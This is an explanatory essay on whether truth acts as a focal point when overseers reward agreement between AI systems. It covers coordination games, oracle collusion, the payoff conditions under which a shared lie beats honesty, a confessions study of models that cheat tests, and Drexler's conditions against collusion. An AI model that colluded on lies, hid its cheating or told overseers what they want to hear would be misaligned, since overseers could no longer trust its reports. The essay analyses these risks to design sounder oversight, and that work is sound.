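# Truth as a focal point in games between AI systems and overseers

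## What is a focal point, and when does oversight of AI need one?

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Economists have since used it to explain how people coordinate when they can't communicate and many options would work equally well.

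Focal points matter to AI safety because an overseer, meaning the person, institution or trusted system that asks the questions and sets the rewards, cannot always check whether an AI system's answer is right. Under several proposals, the overseer instead puts the same question to more than one system and rewards answers that agree. This helps only if the systems agree on the truth, and one argument that they will is that truth is the natural focal point. A "reward" for an AI system is usually a number that a training process uses to make some behaviour more likely. Game theorists speak of payoffs and payments, which mean the same thing here.

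### Coordination games and their equilibria

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching what the others do. Suppose an overseer asks two AI systems, A and B, whether a program contains a security flaw. It does, and both systems know this, but the overseer does not. The overseer therefore compares the two answers and gives each system a payoff of 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The systems cannot communicate. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

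| | B answers "flaw" (true) | B answers "no flaw" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **A answers "flaw" (true)** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A answers "no flaw" (false)** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, a set of strategies s* is an equilibrium if uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ. Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ* is the other players' strategies in s*.

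Start in the top left cell, where both systems tell the truth. If A alone switches to "no flaw", its payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the same goes for B, so this is an equilibrium. It is an honest equilibrium, one in which every system reports what it believes to be true. Now start in the bottom right cell, where both give the false answer. A system that switches to the truth alone also falls from 1 to 0. So "both false" is an equilibrium too, a dishonest one, and it pays exactly as well. (There is one more, in which each system in effect tosses a fair coin. It pays 1/2 on average.)

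*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which two players choose from the same n options and each gets 1 for a match. There are then n equilibria in which both players settle on a single option, and the payoffs give them no reason to prefer any of these. A player who treats all the options alike can only choose at random, and so matches the other player with probability 1/n, or one time in a hundred if there are a hundred options. To do better, players have to use the options' labels, that is, their names and meanings.

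In the table above, "true" and "false" are labels in this sense, because swapping the two words changes none of the payoffs. If the systems do converge on the truth, it is because of something other than the payoffs.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) defines focal points formally. It assigns each equilibrium a salience score, a non-negative number for how much it stands out to a player, and defines the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest score. The definition is tidy, but the scores are still hard to determine. A unique focal point exists only if the players rank the equilibria and break ties in the same way, and no one can tell from the payoff table whether they do.

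### Schelling's question and what people do with it

Schelling's best-known example asks two strangers to meet in New York City when neither can tell the other where or when. He told Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place and time would have worked as well if both people had chosen it, but the students expected other people to think of Grand Central.

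That was an informal survey. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, turned the idea into a controlled experiment by putting the same open questions to people under two sets of instructions. Some could answer however they liked. Others learned that the experimenters had paired them at random with someone else in the room, whose identity they would never know, and that their objective was to give the same answer as that person. The linguist Bart Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the results for four of the questions:

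| Question | Answer | Share when answering freely | Share when trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any flower | Rose | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| Write down any year | 1990 | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Write down any colour | Red | 33.0% | 58.9% |
| Write down any positive number | 1 | 4.5% | 40.0% |

On these figures, two people answering freely would both write 1990 about once in 200 tries, while two people trying to match would both write it more than a third of the time. The most common answer stayed the same only for the flower question. Among free answers, the most common year was 1971, with 8.0%, but 1990 overtook it when people had to match. The most common colour changed from blue to red. The number 1 came behind 7, 2 and 10 among free answers but was easily the most common when people had to match. People trying to match looked for the answer that the other person would also look for, rather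 than just reporting what came to mind and getting lucky. So what someone says when asked plainly is an imperfect guide to what they say when trying to match.

Four questions on a lecturer's slides may well be unusually striking examples. Ballestero and colleagues ran a similar design with 301 people in the United States, using twelve questions such as naming a city or a disease. On average, two randomly drawn people agreed 14% of the time when they only had to give a valid answer and 31% of the time when a match could earn them a dollar. People trying to match did so well above chance, but most pairs still failed.

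The same team put the questions to sixteen language models in November 2025, telling them about a reward without paying one. Independent copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time when simply answering and 72% when told to match. For pairs of different models, the figures were 37% and 53%. Like people, the models changed their answers to suit the task, and the number 1 went from 5.8% of their answers to 78.8%. However, three of the sixteen agreed with their own copies slightly less often when told to match. Aharon and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam set but clearly worse on the Nottingham set, where the cues were more cultural. Letting one model reason for longer did not help. It often produced an elaborate rationale and then took the first option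 on the list, which can serve as a focal point but has no connection with truth.

None of these questions has a true answer, except that a question asking for a flower must be answered with a flower. The experiments show that people and models can coordinate on the same answer, but not which answer they would choose if one option were true and another merely familiar.

### What unequal payments do

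Schelling thought focal points would still work when people's interests partly conflict. Two people who prefer different meeting places still lose everything if they miss each other, so their need to agree should outweigh their disagreement. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* and found the opposite.

*Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) reports a game in which two anonymous students from the same class each chose X or Y. According to the instructions in the paper's web appendix, both students in the equal version received $5 if they matched and nothing otherwise. In the unequal version, matching on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $6, and matching on Y reversed the amounts. Each player therefore stood to gain at least $5 by matching, and only $1 more by matching on their preferred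 option. With equal payments, 76% chose X, so two randomly drawn players would match 64% of the time. With unequal payments, only 33% of Player 1s chose X, compared with 61% of Player 2s, so most players in each role chose the option that paid them $1 more. This rate of matching fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected if both players chose at random.

Parravano and Poulsen tested whether people coordinate better when larger sums give them more reason to think hard. They had 288 students at the University of East Anglia each choose between slips of paper marked A and B. With equal payments, the matching rate was 75% when a match paid £0.50 each, 72% at £5 and 96% at £15. When one player got a fifth more than the other, the rate was about 50% at every level of stakes, so more money helped only when the players' interests coincided. With unequal payments, players may have stopped noticing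 the label, or they may have noticed it and doubted that the other player would act on it. Parravano and Poulsen could not separate the two explanations.

The finding applies to games in which the players want different equilibria, and not to all of those. When everyone earns more from the same equilibrium, people usually coordinate on it. When experimenters frame a game as bargaining over how to divide something of value, cues unrelated to payment have kept a strong effect even though interests conflict. For oversight, the finding matters when the systems' incentives differ. Suppose system A wrote the program and some other part of its training favours "no flaw", while system B gets extra reward for finding flaws. Their payoffs no longer match the table above, and a pull towards truth that rests on the label alone may not be enough for them to coordinate. Coordination on a falsehood that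 the systems find obvious should be equally fragile, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Three claims about honesty

People who defend rewarding agreement often say that honesty is "stable" or "the natural outcome". These phrases can mean three different things, and it is easy to prove one and then rely on another.

**Honesty is an equilibrium.** This means that a system does best by telling the truth if the other systems do. The claim holds in the table only because both systems know about the flaw and each can count on the other knowing. If A has spotted a subtle flaw that it expects B to have missed, A does better by answering "no flaw", even when B is honest. Even where the claim holds, it rules out very little, because "both false" is also an equilibrium.

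**Honesty is the equilibrium with the highest payoff.** This is false in the table, where the honest and dishonest equilibria have equal payoffs. An overseer could break the tie by giving a larger reward for agreement on the truth, but only if it already knew the truth. Some reward rules are designed to give honest reports the advantage without that knowledge.

**Honesty is the equilibrium the players will expect of each other.** This is a claim about beliefs, and the only one of the three that concerns focal points. The payoffs alone can't establish it, so it needs evidence about what these particular players find obvious, like the evidence Mehta and colleagues collected by asking people to name a flower or a year.

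Suppose an overseer gives two AI systems, A and B, a reward of *a* each if both give the true answer, 1 each if both give the false one, and nothing if their answers differ. Let *q* be the probability that A assigns to B telling the truth. A then expects *a* × *q* from the truth and 1 − *q* from the falsehood, so the truth is the better choice when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *a*). This threshold is one half when the rewards are equal, and one quarter when agreeing on the truth earns three times as much. But a system that is more than 90% sure its partner will repeat a familiar falsehood will repeat it too, even if agreeing on the truth would have earned nine times as much. A larger reward for honesty lowers the confidence a system needs in its partner's honesty, but does not give it that confidence.

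### Which kinds of oversight need a focal point

Whether any of this matters for a given method of oversight depends on where the reward comes from.

When AI systems are rewarded for agreeing with each other, they are playing the game in the table, which has more than one equilibrium. Which one they reach depends on the answer each expects the others to give. Asking one system the same question many times and rewarding the most common answer creates the same game, with copies of one model as the players. Copies coordinate on an answer more easily than different models do, whether or not that answer is true.

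A single AI system rewarded by a fixed judge, meaning a human or model whose verdict determines the reward, has nobody to coordinate with. It does best by giving whatever answer the judge is most likely to accept, so a judge who is easy to fool creates a problem of persuasion rather than coordination. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. If one of two debaters wins exactly what the other loses, they have no common interest in coordinating. Their game can still have several equilibria, but by a classical theorem of John von Neumann, each debater's payoff is the same in all of them, and each can choose an equilibrium strategy without guessing which one the other has chosen. The debaters do face a problem of choosing among equilibria if both can gain from the same verdict. If judges are also rewarded for agreeing with other judges, the judges face that problem instead.

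An overseer doesn't need a focal point when it rewards answers by checking them against the facts. Suppose the overseer has an expert inspect the program in detail and gives each system a payoff of 1 if its own answer was right. B's answer no longer affects A's payoff, so A does best by giving the answer it believes, whatever it expects of B, and "both false" stops being an equilibrium. But expert checks are expensive, and an overseer who could run one for every question would not have needed the systems to agree. The overseer can spend less by rewarding agreement most of the time and verifying a few randomly chosen answers, which are called spot checks. Whether the dishonest equilibrium survives then depends on how often the overseer checks and how much the result of a check changes a system's payoff.

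## Why would honest answers be the natural point of agreement?

An early version of the argument concerns oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. This restriction limits the harm they can do directly, but people act on their answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warn in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate users through their answers, because doing so would give the oracles more control over the world. An overseer who can't check an oracle's answers therefore needs some other reason to believe them.

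Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, suggested using several oracles. The overseer prevents them from communicating, asks each the same question and compares the answers. To get away with a lie, an oracle has to guess which lie the others will tell, whereas one that tells the truth only has to guess that the others will too.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, applied the same idea to people. In *SchellingCoin*, Buterin (2014) proposed paying people to report facts, such as an exchange rate, if their reports were close to everyone else's. He called truth "arguably the most powerful Schelling point" and compared his scheme to the old police practice of questioning suspects in separate rooms. Suspects can easily agree by telling the truth, he wrote, but find it nearly impossible to coordinate on any specific lie.

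For oracles, the argument has four premises:

1. Each oracle can work out the true answer, and expects the others to work it out too.
2. Disagreement is costly to the oracles, for example because the overseer will stop using them.
3. The oracles can't communicate or settle on a lie in advance.
4. No single falsehood stands out to them as much as the truth does.

If all four conditions hold, each oracle expects the others to tell the truth and does best by telling it too. The overseer can arrange the penalty and the separation, but it has much less control over whether some falsehood stands out. Although separation stops the oracles from planning a lie together, each may still expect the others to think of the same one. Schelling's students couldn't communicate either, and many of them still chose Grand Central.

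### How sure does a liar need to be?

Suppose two oracles, A and B, both know the true answer. If both tell the truth, each gets 0. If both give the same falsehood, each gains *g*, the value to them of misleading the overseer. If their answers differ, each loses *d*. A believes that B will tell the truth with probability *t* and will give the falsehood A is considering with probability *q*. Otherwise, B will give some other false answer.

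A's expected payoffs are then:

- from the truth: −*d*(1 − *t*)
- from the falsehood: *gq* − *d*(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives *gq* + *d*(*q* − *t*), which is how much better A does by lying than by being honest. This is positive exactly when *q*/*t* is greater than *d*/(*g* + *d*). With *g* = 1 and *d* = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so A does better by lying only if A thinks B is more than 0.9 times as likely to tell the same lie as to tell the truth.

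When there are many possible lies, this condition is hard to meet. Suppose A expects B to lie 60% of the time and thinks B is equally likely to choose any of twelve falsehoods. Then *t* is 0.4, *q* is 0.05 for each falsehood, and the ratio is only one eighth. A should tell the truth even though it expects B to lie more often than not. Lying would be the better choice only if *g* were greater than 63, which is seven times the penalty. So the systems don't need to trust each other much for the argument to work, as long as their lies would be spread across many falsehoods.

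Yes-or-no questions are much less favourable, because they have only one false answer, so every lie is the same. If the question is whether a program contains a security flaw, *q* is 1 − *t*, and A needs to believe that B will be honest at least 53% of the time. The overseer could instead ask where the flaw is, which allows many more wrong answers, though "there isn't one" would still be a fairly obvious lie to choose.

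A natural response is to make disagreement more expensive. The table shows what this achieves when *g* is 1.

| Penalty for disagreement, *d* | Lying pays when *q*/*t* is greater than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.999 |

The threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it. Once *q* is at least as large as *t*, no penalty for disagreement deters lying, so deterrence depends on what the systems expect of each other. If *q* is larger than *t*, a bigger penalty makes lying more attractive, because an honest A is then more likely than a lying A to be the odd one out. With *t* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.5, lying beats telling the truth by 0.95 when the penalty is 9 and by 50.45 when it is 999.

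Adding more oracles has a similar limitation. Suppose that every answer has to match, and that A thinks the others will choose independently, each with the same *t* and *q*. The relevant ratio is then *q*/*t* raised to the power of the number of other oracles. If *q*/*t* is 0.95, A does better by lying when there is one other oracle, but with three the ratio falls to about 0.86 and A does better by being honest. If *q*/*t* is greater than 1, however, each additional oracle raises the ratio and makes honesty less attractive. And if whatever makes a lie obvious to one oracle makes it obvious to all, their choices aren't independent and extra oracles add little.

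The argument therefore works only if *t* is comfortably larger than *q* for every falsehood a system might consider. Its defenders give three reasons to expect this.

### The world gives every system the same signal

In Buterin's example of a focal point, two prisoners who must pick the same number from a list both pick 100000, and he admits that nothing supports this choice except what each expects of the other. Two systems can agree on a true answer without thinking about each other. If they inspect the same program, for example, both can find the flaw because it is there. Two liars usually have nothing comparable to lead them to the same invented answer.

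Honest answers work best as a point of agreement when the question is precise. Buterin recommended asking for the price on a named exchange at a stated minute, or rounding the figure, so that honest reports would match. Two honest systems could easily disagree about whether a program is "safe", but they should agree about whether a given input makes it crash.

The signal also has to be strong enough for every system to detect, and each system has to believe that the others have detected it. If A has found a subtle flaw and expects B to have missed it, B's honest mistake counts towards *q* just as much as a lie would. So *t* can fall below *q* even when nobody intends to deceive, and this is most likely on hard questions, where an overseer most needs help.

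### A lie needs further lies

True answers to related questions fit together without extra effort. If a program has a flaw, each system can find the line that causes it, the input that triggers it and the change that removes it. Two systems that invent a flaw must also invent all of these details, and their inventions must match.

Suppose the overseer asks four follow-up questions. Two liars who start from the same falsehood and match on each follow-up half the time will give the same complete story only about 6% of the time. Two honest systems that match on each follow-up 95% of the time will agree on all four 81% of the time. Even if the lie and the truth were equally likely at the start, so that *q*/*t* was 1, a single follow-up question would reduce the ratio to about 0.53. Follow-up questions can therefore change the ratio itself, which a larger penalty can't do.

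Research on suspects supports part of this argument. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed 20 studies. In 13 of them, interviewers questioned group members separately. Truth-telling groups seldom prepared for their interviews. They relied on memory and assumed their statements would agree, as the argument predicts. Liars had to think about what the others might be saying as well as their own story, so they tended to prepare a simple shared one.

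Prepared lying groups were often as consistent as truthful ones, and sometimes more so. Vernham and colleagues explain that liars repeat what they rehearsed, while truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory and add, lose or alter details. In one study of adults, observers who judged honesty from consistency were right between 52.5% and 70% of the time. Real offenders prepare too. The advice in a terrorist training manual that police in Manchester found in 2000 is to practise answers to likely questions and keep to the cover story even when confronted with evidence.

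Liars who have rehearsed a story together tend to contradict each other when asked questions they didn't expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij, Leal and colleagues separately interviewed the members of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some of the pairs were lying. Lying pairs agreed with each other as much as truthful pairs did on questions that liars could anticipate, but less on unexpected ones, such as those about the layout of the room. Using the answers to the unexpected questions, the researchers could correctly classify between 60% and 80% of people. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (2019) gives the usual explanation, which is that truth-tellers can recall an answer while liars have to make one up on the spot.

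The technique does not always work so well. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) found that interviewers who asked unexpected questions still judged who was lying no better than chance. But an overseer of AI systems could mechanically check whether two sets of answers match, which is a different task from judging whether someone is lying.

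Two AI systems with access to the same file don't have to rely on fading memory, so their honest answers should match more closely than people's do. But two copies of one model may well invent the same story without any contact, much as suspects can after rehearsing, and may even give the same false answer to a question neither expected. Some lies also need hardly any detail. Falsely saying "I found no flaw" gives the overseer much less to follow up than inventing a flaw would, just as keeping a story simple works for suspects.

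### Honest answering needs no model of the other players

A system only has to understand the question to report what it finds. If it lies, it still has to understand the question well enough to avoid being obviously wrong, and it also has to predict the other systems' answers so that its lie matches theirs. Honesty is therefore the easier policy if prediction is difficult or unreliable.

This reason needs qualifying, because the argument is about systems that would lie if they benefited from it. Such a system can find the honest answer without thinking about the others, but it can't decide whether to give that answer without estimating *t* and *q*. It can, however, reason that the truth is also the answer the others will find easiest to produce. For systems that don't reason strategically, the reason applies to training instead, which may be more likely to produce a simple policy that earns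 the reward than a complicated one.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) relies on a similar idea. A model gives its main answer and then writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward it earned by cheating and earn more by admitting it. The reward model has no reliable record of whether the model cheated, but OpenAI says honesty tends to emerge anyway because a truthful account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a coherent fabrication that the reward model would score as honest. OpenAI calls this a key assumption.

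Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe honesty as the path of least resistance in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. In their example, a model faces a difficult coding task and has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes the tests but a 50% chance of tricking the reward model, so it does best by cheating. Even if a dishonest confession would also trick its judge 50% of the time, an honest one gets more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. This is quite likely, since the model can show how it cheated.

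One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to label them with false word counts, which made the judge worse at noticing broken rules. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted to nearly all of its failures. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. Most of these misses came from real confusion about the instructions or about what the model had done.

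The result is good evidence that a truthful account can beat a fabricated one even when the judge is easy to fool. But the experiment involves one model and one judge, and the model doesn't have to match anyone, so the result can't show what several systems would expect of each other. An admission of a specific fault is also unusually easy to verify. Many of the answers an overseer wants are harder to check. For example, it is far harder to confirm that a program has no flaws than to confirm one flaw that somebody has pointed out.

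Honesty is easy only compared with an elaborate lie. If finding a flaw takes hours of analysis, saying "no flaw" without looking is easier, and a system may expect the others to take the same shortcut. Aharon and colleagues saw something similar when models trying to coordinate chose the first option on the list.

### Conditions that make collusion fragile

The engineer Eric Drexler has asked what would make it hard for AI systems to deceive an overseer together, in response to the objection that superintelligent systems set to check each other would inevitably collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates a list of conditions from his earlier technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The first two columns of the table below paraphrase his list, and the third relates each condition to the liar's problem.

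| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Effect on a would-be liar |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | More partners have to choose the same lie |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | One truthful answer can expose the lie |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | A given lie is less likely to occur to everyone, or to benefit everyone |
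| Free communication | Few, controlled channels | The systems can't easily agree on a lie beforehand |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe | The systems can't build up a habit of lying together |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Little shared knowledge of them | It is harder to guess who else is answering and what they want |

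Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to create the conditions in the middle column anyway. They get better answers from several competing systems, they want dedicated critics, and they can use fixed models that treat each problem separately. He concludes that overseers could use superintelligent systems to work on safety without trusting any one of them.

His case is strongest where the systems' objectives are opposed. If one system gains when the overseer believes that a program is safe and another gains by exposing flaws, the second has no reason to say there are no flaws when it knows of one. His case is weaker when the second opinion comes from another copy of the same model, which is usually the cheapest option for developers. The copy has the same history and was probably trained towards the same objectives. Ballestero and colleagues also found that copies match each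 other more easily than different models do.

This list is also in tension with the argument that truth is focal. Differences between systems make it harder to coordinate on a lie, but they can also make it harder to coordinate on the truth. A system with a different specialism may miss the flaw, and a system that knows nothing about the others can't be sure they have seen the same evidence. In the calculation, diversity can lower *t* as well as *q*, and it helps only if *q* falls proportionally more. An overseer would therefore want to give every system the relevant evidence and tell each one that the others have it, while withholding the others' identities and aims. This isn't easy with language models, since they learn from much of the same text and may already know a good deal about each other.

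### Pleasing answers and alarms

Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that separated oracles could also converge on the answer that would most please the listeners. Like the truth, this answer has a common source in the world, and the oracles can find it without communicating because each can work out roughly what the overseer hopes to hear. For example, a company about to release a program would like to hear that the program has no flaws, and both A and B know this. If each also thinks the other is inclined to please, *q* can easily exceed *t*.

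They concluded that the method works best as an alarm. If a question has only one right answer and two oracles answer differently, at least one of them is wrong. The overseer can see this without knowing the right answer or whether the cause is a lie or a mistake, and can then look more closely. On hard questions, honest mistakes will set off the alarm quite often, which takes up time but is not necessarily a fault.

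Punishing disagreement makes it less useful as an alarm. If the overseer penalises both oracles whenever they differ, A has a reason not to report a subtle flaw that B has probably missed. Without the penalty, A can report the flaw at no risk, but a deceptive oracle can also lie at no risk. Penalising only the oracle that is wrong would avoid both problems, but the overseer would first have to work out which one it is.

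## When is agreement evidence of truth?

Disagreement between oracles can warn an overseer that something is wrong, but it is harder to say what the overseer learns when the oracles agree. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis studied this problem using the example of several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report alone might do little to confirm the story, but Lewis concluded that the agreement makes it highly probable. False witnesses could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several of them would be very unlikely to invent the same one. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he compared such a coincidence to drawing repeatedly from a great many marbles and getting the only white one each time.

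To judge whether agreement is evidence of truth, the overseer needs to know how likely two false answers are to match. A liar faces the same problem when it estimates how likely its partner is to tell the same lie. Both probabilities depend on how widely the wrong answers are spread.

### Two witnesses and eleven answers

Suppose a question has eleven possible answers, which the overseer considers equally likely at first. Each witness has a 40% chance of being right. After hearing one witness, the overseer should raise the probability of that witness's answer from about 9% to 40%. Then a second witness gives the same answer.

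If errors spread evenly over the ten wrong answers, each witness gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.06. Both witnesses are right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability 10 × 0.06² = 0.036. So an answer they agree on is true with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.036), or about 82%. As Lewis thought, their agreement is good evidence even though each witness is wrong more often than right.

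Now suppose every witness who errs gives the same wrong answer, and the overseer doesn't know which answer that is. The witnesses still agree on the truth with probability 0.16, but they agree on the falsehood with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The agreed answer is therefore true with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. With a single witness it was 40%, so hearing a second witness agree should make the overseer less confident. Each further witness who agrees lowers the probability more.

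| Witnesses, all giving the same answer | Chance it is true if errors spread evenly | Chance it is true if all errors fall on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 82% | 31% |
| 3 | 97% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 12% |

Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If half of all errors are the same popular wrong answer and the rest are spread evenly, two agreeing witnesses are right about 62% of the time. A second witness's agreement adds nothing once the popular answer makes up about 81% of errors. With many witnesses, that threshold falls to two thirds, because each witness is then as likely to give the popular wrong answer as the true one.

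The rate at which the witnesses agree can mislead an overseer who doesn't know how accurate they are. If each witness is right 40% of the time, they agree on 52% of questions when all errors fall on one answer, compared with about 20% when errors spread evenly. An overseer who assumed an even spread would conclude from 52% agreement that each witness was right about 72% of the time. One who had checked their accuracy and knew it was 40% would recognise so much agreement as a warning that the witnesses were making the same errors.

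### Separate witnesses may not be independent

Lewis insisted that the witnesses be independent. Without that requirement, he wrote, unreliable reporters would serve the truth by getting together and fudging their stories into agreement (quoted in Olsson, 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*). Keeping witnesses apart prevents this, but doesn't by itself make them independent.

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann imagine a murder case with three sources. One says the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but this is little evidence that they are true if the sources had a chance to confer, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. Similarly, two AI systems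 could inspect a program separately and both rely on the same code comment, in which someone wrote incorrectly that the program had been tested.

The standard definition is conditional independence. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two witnesses' reports that A is true. The reports are conditionally independent if

- P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and
- P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).

This means that once you know whether A is true, hearing one witness report it tells you nothing more about whether the other will too. The witnesses who share a popular wrong answer don't meet this condition, even though they never communicate. If A is false, the overseer initially gives each witness a 6% chance of reporting it. But once one witness has done so, A must be the popular error, and the chance that the other reports it too rises to 60%.

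Each report must also be evidence by itself. The philosopher Laurence BonJour thought that enough agreement between independent witnesses could make a story credible even if their individual reports were worthless. He was wrong if independence means conditional independence. The odds on A after reports E₁ and E₂ are then the original odds multiplied by P(E₁ | A)/P(E₁ | not A) and by P(E₂ | A)/P(E₂ | not A). A worthless report is as likely when A is false as when it is true, so both factors are 1 and the odds don't change. For example, if two witnesses guess at random among eleven equally likely answers, an answer they agree on still has only a 1 in 11 chance of being true. Olsson proved the same result for witnesses who report different claims that support each other.

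This result doesn't hold under all assumptions. Michael Huemer (2006), in a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, points out that reports that provide no evidence individually can still support a claim together if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true. He adds that this assumption is no easier to justify than the ones it replaces. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that the result doesn't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details, the sort of agreement an overseer looks for by asking follow-up questions.

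### Is a more coherent story more likely to be true?

Witnesses often report different things that fit together, as in the murder case. Philosophers call this coherence and have proposed several ways to measure it. Two theorems show that no measure of the usual kind can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more probable, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. An overseer who used such a measure to score long reports could therefore give the less probable report the higher score.

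*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) proves one of these theorems with a numerical example. Each story below consists of three claims from three independent sources. The first four rows give the probabilities before the sources report, and the last two give the probability, after they report, that all three claims are true.

| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
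| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| **All true, given highly reliable sources** | 61% | 65% |
| **All true, given less reliable sources** | 17% | 15% |

A highly reliable source here is ten times as likely to make its claim if the claim is true as if it is false, and a less reliable source is twice as likely. Highly reliable sources are very unlikely to make two errors at once, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in Story 1. Less reliable sources could easily make two errors, which is the main danger in Story 2. Whichever story a measure ranks as more coherent, that story is less likely than the other to be true at some level of reliability.

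The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Coherence is a property of a whole set of claims.
- It depends only on the probabilities of those claims and their combinations.
- Any two sets can be ranked by coherence.
- The more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

These assumptions can't all hold. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest is the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. In their 2003 paper, they count one set as more coherent than another only if it has the advantage at every level of reliability, which leaves some pairs unranked. Coherence in this sense gives a reason to believe a story, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

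Olsson's theorem, from *Against Coherence* (2005), concerns two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. It assumes that the witnesses are independent and individually credible, that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what they say, and that the overseer can revise an initial estimate of their reliability after hearing them. For any coherence measure that scores some of these cases differently, Olsson shows how to choose the initial estimate so that the more coherent case is the less probable one. Roughly, agreement on a surprising claim is evidence that the witnesses are reliable, but the claim was less likely to begin with, and either effect can outweigh the other.

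Critics have mostly attacked the assumptions behind the two theorems. Huemer objects that coherence may depend on who is speaking as well as on what they say. An unlikely story becomes more coherent when several witnesses each tell it, but not when one witness repeats it, and a measure based only on the claims gives both cases the same score. He also disputes what "other things being equal" should cover. If the initial probability of each claim is held fixed, at least one well-known measure ranks the more probable set higher. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven 2007) suggests further ways to resist both theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding more and more fixed could eventually make the connection between coherence and truth true by definition.

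Others accept the theorems but think coherence is still a useful guide. According to the same encyclopedia, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually goes with higher probability. Hartmann himself now defends a measure that he says tracks truth better than its rivals. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) argues that coherence is probably the best guide when more direct evidence is lacking.

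The theorems imply that an overseer can't use a score for how coherent a report is in place of an estimate of how reliable its sources are. The calculation with eleven answers is unaffected, because it uses the witnesses' reliability and the spread of their errors as well as their agreement.

### The relabelling symmetry

These witnesses report what they believe. AI systems may not if an overseer rewards them for agreeing. A short proof shows that a reward based only on whether reports match can't give them a reason to report what they believe.

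Suppose each of several systems answers "true" or "false", and its payoff depends only on which reports match. Let σ be the operation that swaps the two words. Two reports match after the swap exactly when they matched before it, so for every system i and every list of reports r₁, …, rₙ,

uᵢ(σ(r₁), …, σ(rₙ)) = uᵢ(r₁, …, rₙ).

Swapping everyone's reports therefore leaves every payoff unchanged and turns any equilibrium into another equilibrium. If a system could gain by changing its strategy after the swap, it could also have gained from the corresponding change in the original equilibrium, because swapping all the reports back leaves payoffs the same. But in an equilibrium, no system can gain by changing only its own strategy. So if honesty is an equilibrium, always reporting the opposite of the truth is one too, with the same payoffs.

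*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives an example of relabelling in which all participants call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The number of possible relabellings grows with the number of possible answers. For L answers there are L! (L factorial), including the honest one, which is almost 40 million for eleven answers.

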